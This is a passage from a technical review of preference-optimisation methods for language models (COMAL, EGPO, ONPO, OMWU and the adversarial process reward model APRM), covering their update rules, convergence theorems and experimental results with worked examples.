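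The choice of judge also matters. With GPT-4 as the judge, iterative IPO scored slightly higher than COMAL in three of four combinations of model and benchmark, where the benchmarks were AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks compare each model with a fixed opponent, so a policy meant to do well against every opponent may not score highest.

All three papers that solve a sequence of penalised games measured distance from equilibrium in small games. Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, Liu and colleagues tested COMAL on the three-answer loop, and Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on the synthetic game and rock-paper-scissors. For language models, Liu and colleagues plotted every checkpoint's average win rate against a fixed set of models. That average would show a general decline but could hide a late checkpoint's losses to an early one. Wang and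 colleagues reported how each round of MPO did against the starting model and on benchmarks, but not against earlier rounds.

Head-to-head results give a lower bound on the duality gap. In a symmetric preference game, a policy's gap is twice the amount by which its best opponent's win rate exceeds one half. COMAL's 60.2% win rate against iterative IPO on Llama 3 means that iterative IPO's gap was at least 0.2 under that judge. No model in the comparison beat COMAL, so the results give no lower bound above zero for COMAL's own gap. Training a new opponent to beat COMAL's final model would give a better estimate.

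## Updates that look one step ahead: EGPO, ONPO and OMWU

Penalizing distance from a reference policy can stop the spiral, but it shifts the equilibrium unless the reference moves too. Another approach keeps the game as it is and changes the training step. Plain steps fail in the xy game because each player responds to the opponent's current position, even though the opponent is about to move. Extragradient and optimistic updates respond to an estimate of the opponent's next position instead.

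### A trial step

An extragradient step begins with a trial. In the xy game, both players take a plain step to

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

They measure the gradient there, return to where they started and apply it:

x_new = x − ηy′ = (1 − η²)x − ηy

y_new = y + ηx′ = (1 − η²)y + ηx

The terms with η move the pair around the circle, as before. The new terms, −η²x and −η²y, point straight at the equilibrium. The squared distance from equilibrium therefore changes by a factor of

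(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴

per step, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the distance falls to 0.61 of its initial value after 100 steps.

A plain step with a penalty of strength τ = η that pulls towards (0, 0) gives exactly the same update. But the penalty works this well only because its reference point, (0, 0), happens to be the equilibrium. The trial step needs no reference point, though it requires computing a second gradient at every step.

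### Reusing the last gradient

Optimistic updates avoid the second gradient by extrapolating from the last two:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(2yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(2xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

The expression 2yₜ − yₜ₋₁ is where the critic will be next if it repeats its last move. With η = 0.1, the distance again falls to about 0.61 after 100 steps, with half as many gradients. The forecast is less reliable when the players move fast, so this method converges only for η below about 0.58.

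Both ideas also work on preference loops. In the three-answer loop with 80% win rates, the same linear analysis as before shows that a policy near the uniform one returns to it if η is below 5.8 for extragradient steps or below 3.3 for optimistic steps.

### Two losses for language models

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply the trial step to the penalised preference game. Apart from constants that make the probabilities add up to 1, the two steps are

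log π′(y) = (1 − ητ) log πₜ(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ πₜ)

log πₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − ητ) log πₜ(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π′).

The first line alone is ordinary mirror descent. The second line also starts from πₜ but uses each answer's win rate against the trial policy π′.

To train a language model this way, they use a form of the IPO loss. It takes two answers y and z to be scored and a third answer c as their common opponent. With I(y, c) = 1 if the judge prefers y to c and 0 otherwise, the loss is

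(log[π(y)/π(z)] − log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(z)] − [I(y, c) − I(z, c)]/τ)².

In the trial step, c comes from the current policy, while in the real step it comes from the trial policy and the model restarts from the weights it had before the trial step. If y and z are drawn uniformly from all possible answers, one gradient step on this loss equals, on average, one line of the update. Most earlier methods call for fully minimising a loss in every round. In practice they stop early, and their theorems don't account for the resulting error.

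Zhou and colleagues sample answers from the current model at temperature 2, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position, because uniform draws from all possible texts would be gibberish. The method does not match the theory exactly, because of this sampling and because different answers share parameters. Each update needs two batches of answers and verdicts, one for the trial step and one for the real step.

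ONPO (Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization) uses the optimistic update and has no penalty in its game. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, keep two policies. Policy π writes the answers, and policy π′ accumulates the win rates:

log π′ₜ₊₁(y) = log π′ₜ(y) + η P(y ≻ πₜ)

log πₜ₊₁(y) = log π′ₜ₊₁(y) + η P(y ≻ πₜ)

The second line adds the latest win rate again, as a forecast of the next one. To carry out each line, ONPO fits a model to pairs of answers by minimising

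(log[π(w)/π(l)] − log[π_old(w)/π_old(l)] − η/2)²,

where w is the winner, l is the loser and π_old is the policy on the right-hand side of that line. The target η/2 is the same for every pair, but an answer that usually wins gets pushed up more often. If the pairs are random draws from πₜ, the best fit turns these pushes into the average win rates in the update.

Both fits use the same answers and verdicts, so the forecast requires no extra sampling or judging. It does require a second round of training on each batch and storage for a second model.

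### How fast they converge, and on what conditions

Linear convergence means that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. Zhou and colleagues prove it for EGPO's last iterate. After T rounds, the expected KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium to the policy is at most

(1 − ητ)^T · KL₀ + 4σ² log(3N)/τ,

where KL₀ is the initial divergence, N is the number of possible answers and σ measures the noise in the estimated win rates.

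The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), which is practically zero for a language model. This limit seems avoidable, because it arises from an inequality in the proof that bounds the preference matrix by N. Every preference lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 is enough, and the limit becomes 1/(τ + 3). At τ = 0.01, reducing the first term tenfold then takes about 690 rounds, however many answers there are.

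The noise term is a more serious limit, and taking smaller steps doesn't lower it. Suppose each answer's win rate is estimated from 100 yes-or-no verdicts, so σ² is 0.0025. With 100 possible answers, the noise term is 0.57 nats at τ = 0.1 and 5.7 nats at τ = 0.01. A uniform policy is never more than 4.6 nats from equilibrium, so at the weaker penalty the bound doesn't guarantee that the trained policy is any closer to equilibrium than a uniform one.

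EGPO can also approach the equilibrium of the original game. With a uniform reference policy and τ set to ε/(4 log N), it brings the duality gap below ε in a number of rounds that grows roughly as 1/ε. The theorem assumes exact win rates, and the developer has to choose ε before training because ε determines the penalty.

For ONPO, Zhang and colleagues bound the duality gap of the mixture of all T policies by 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence any policy can have from the initial one. Without the forecast, the bound is 4√D/√T. The gap never exceeds 1, so with D = 100 the first bound is informative only after 40 rounds and the second only after 1,600. They give three rounds as typical in practice.

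They also state that the last iterate converges linearly if η is at most 1/8 and the equilibrium is unique. Uniqueness is doubtful for text. Suppose two answers differ only by an extra space and the judge treats them alike. If an equilibrium uses one of them, moving some of its probability to the other gives another equilibrium. The theorems also assume exact win rates.

### OMWU and equilibria that use every answer

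The optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) is the same ideal rule as ONPO's. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replace the uniqueness condition with the condition that some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. They prove that, under this condition, OMWU's last iterate converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game after an initial phase. If there are several equilibria, it approaches the one closest to the starting policy in KL divergence.

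The initial phase can include oscillations, and rare answers take time to become common. Suppose one answer has nearly all the probability, while a better answer has a probability of one in a billion and beats the current policy 80% of the time. With η = 0.5, the better answer's probability grows by about 16% a round, so the answer takes about 140 rounds to become common.

Let p be the smallest probability of any answer at equilibrium. The bound on the length of the initial phase grows as 1/p⁶, and the guaranteed rate of convergence afterwards scales as p³. With ten equally likely answers, 1/p⁶ is a million. The corresponding factor in an earlier analysis, from 2020, would be 10⁴⁰. Chen and colleagues believe that neither of their bounds is tight. They also cite a proof that OMWU's last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in games with two actions.

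The condition on the equilibrium is much like the one in COMAL's theorem and just as implausible for text, because a single answer that loses to all the others violates it. Under a Bradley-Terry judge, it holds only if all answers have the same score.

The condition is rare even without bad answers. If the margin for each pair of answers is an independent random number from a range centred on zero, the condition holds one time in four with three answers, whenever they form a loop. It holds one time in 1,024 with 11 answers, and almost never with an even number.

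The theorem would be more relevant if training first removed bad answers and left a small set of good ones that form loops. But the theorem doesn't cover that first stage, because it assumes its condition holds for all answers from the start.

| | EGPO | ONPO | OMWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game solved | Penalised, or the original to a chosen accuracy | Original | Original |
| Condition for last-iterate convergence | Small enough steps | Unique equilibrium | An equilibrium that uses every answer |
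| Effect of noisy win rates | Leaves a fixed error | Not covered | Not covered |
| New batches of answers per update | Two | One | One |

### Experiments on small games

Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on games with ten answers and random preferences. With exact win rates, the penalised duality gap fell exponentially, as the theorem predicts, until it reached the limit of numerical precision at 10⁻⁶. EGPO's lead was largest at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty they tried. With stronger penalties, ordinary mirror descent did about as well.

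Random games with ten answers almost never meet OMWU's condition, so Chen and colleagues constructed games that do. They usually chose one or more policies, then generated preferences under which those policies are equilibria. OMWU's gap in the original game fell linearly in all the games with ten answers. Methods with a penalty of 0.001 levelled off at a gap that depended on the penalty. OMWU also did best when a small neural network represented a policy over 100 answers, though the gap was noisy.

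ONPO, MPO and SPPO all failed to converge in these games, even after an extensive search for better settings. ONPO and OMWU have the same ideal update, so the update rule can't explain ONPO's failure. OMWU takes single gradient steps on a loss like EGPO's, while ONPO involves minimising a loss in each round, and Chen and colleagues suggest that ten inner steps were too few for that. The three failed methods already took three to ten times as long to run as the others. A convergence theorem for an ideal update is therefore of little use if the update is poorly approximated in training.

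### Experiments on language models

Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2 models with 2 billion parameters on a safety dataset for ten epochs. A judge of the same size compared the answers during training and in the final evaluation. For each method, they selected the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the starting model, which were 76.9% and 77.4% for EGPO. The table gives the range over pairs of checkpoints.

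| Opponent | EGPO's win rate against it | Its win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 50.6–53.1% | 70.2–71.9% |
| Nash-MD with the IPO-type loss | 53.3–56.0% | 72.8–72.9% |
| Mirror descent | 56.4–57.9% | 71.8–72.8% |
| Online IPO with pairs from the current model | 64.8–66.2% | 66.3–66.8% |
| Nash-MD with policy gradient | 73.6–74.2% | 55.1–55.2% |

The comparison with mirror descent is the most informative because mirror descent uses only EGPO's trial step. Adding the second step raised the head-to-head win rate to about 57% but doubled the work per update.

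Zhou and colleagues say the judge's preferences are non-transitive because MPO beats Nash-MD directly but does worse than Nash-MD against the starting model. These results don't form a loop, because both methods beat the starting model. The methods' head-to-head results form a complete ranking, from EGPO at the top to policy-gradient Nash-MD at the bottom. The experiment therefore supports EGPO as a training method but doesn't show that looking ahead prevented a cycle. EGPO's selected checkpoints came from epochs 5 and 8, so they aren't last iterates.

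Zhang and colleagues tested ONPO with a judge that compares answers in pairs, so its preferences can form loops. On AlpacaEval, ONPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-corrected win rate to 42.8%, compared with 35.3% for INPO, the best of three alternatives. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, the figures were 48.6% and 44.2%. On Arena-Hard, ONPO led 29.7% to 25.3% with Mistral but trailed 36.4% to 37.0% with Llama.

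ONPO's gains may not come from the forecast. ONPO trains twice on each batch. It also counts the latest win rates twice, so three updates add four rounds' worth of win rates to the log-probabilities, while three plain updates with the same η would add three. ONPO stayed ahead of the alternatives on Mistral when η varied between 67 and 200, so step size alone is a less likely explanation. But even the smallest of those values is more than 500 times the limit in the last-iterate theorem. A fairer comparison would use a plain method that also trains twice on each batch.

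ONPO's training pairs also were not the random draws from the policy that its loss assumes. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and a tournament picked a winner and a loser.

Chen and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to reproduce their OMWU result on a large language model. OMWU therefore has no evidence from language models, although it has the strongest claim about the original game.

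### A generator of errors and a learned critic

The three methods above use a fixed judge. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies optimistic steps to a critic that also learns. A process reward model judges each step of a chain of reasoning, not only the final answer. In the paper's method, APRM, a generator rewrites a correct step of a mathematical solution to make it wrong, and the critic labels the result correct or incorrect.

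| Generated step | Critic's label | Generator's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Right | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Right | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The rewards don't add up to a constant, so the game isn't zero-sum. But as long as every generated step is wrong, the critic's reward is 1 minus twice the generator's, so the two players' interests are directly opposed and the game can cycle like a zero-sum game.

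A program decides whether a step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. The generator could exploit this by rewording a correct step until the program marks it as wrong. If the critic then rightly accepts the step, the generator earns +1 and the critic loses 1.

Both players start from Llama-3.1-8B and train with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, modified to take optimistic gradient steps. KL penalties and entropy bonuses regularize both policies. Half of the critic's examples are correct steps, and the other half come from the current generator and, to prevent forgetting, earlier versions of it.

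The players take turns, each making five updates while the other stays frozen, but the optimistic formula assumes that both move at the same time. In the xy game, the previous gradient adds information only at the first update of each turn, because the opponent doesn't move during the rest. With η = 0.1, this one correction still shrinks the distance to equilibrium by about 5% per pair of turns if the optimiser keeps the gradient from before the opponent's turn. If it discards that gradient, the players orbit without converging.

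Juneja and colleagues argue that the penalties make each player's objective strongly concave in its own policy, and that optimistic steps therefore converge linearly to a unique equilibrium. This inference works in zero-sum games, where the players' effects on each other cancel, but not in general. Suppose both players in the xy game want to raise xy, and each has a penalty of τ/2 times the square of its own position. Each objective is strongly concave in the player's own variable, but the pair still moves outward when τ is below 1. A convergence proof for APRM would have to rule out this kind of behavior.

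Juneja and colleagues tested the critic by having it choose among candidate reasoning steps from four larger or similar-sized models. The strongest trained alternative was ReST-MCTS, whose critic learns from a tree search over solutions. On OlympiadBench, APRM raised accuracy by 3.7 to 6.4 points over ReST-MCTS, depending on the solver. On MATH500, which resembles the training problems, APRM matched ReST-MCTS with one solver and did slightly worse with the other three. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points, but simple averages of its printed scores give 2.3.

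An ablation with GPT-OSS-20B as the solver supports the modified optimiser:

| Training | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full APRM | 91.0% | 73.0% | 90.0% |
| No entropy bonus | 86.4% | 69.4% | 85.5% |
| No optimistic steps | 84.6% | 67.9% | 83.7% |
| Neither | 83.6% | 67.2% | 82.8% |

ReST-MCTS scored 91.0%, 68.3% and 84.7% with the same solver, so APRM without the optimistic steps did worse than ReST-MCTS on all three benchmarks. Of these experiments, this one is the most directly relevant to look-ahead in a contest between a language model and a learned critic. But it measures final accuracy, which could improve for reasons other than less cycling. Juneja and colleagues didn't ablate the KL penalty or the old negatives in this table.

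Their examples suggest progress during training. On a problem about dice, the early generator miscounted the odd faces, while the late one took a plain average of probabilities instead of a weighted one. Testing the final critic on the early mistakes would show whether it still caught them. The critic missed solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, perhaps because the generator seldom made such errors.

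Juneja and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim to find the Nash equilibrium, and that its existence doesn't mean gradient training will reach it. In their conclusion, they leave large-scale training dynamics and more stable algorithms to future work.
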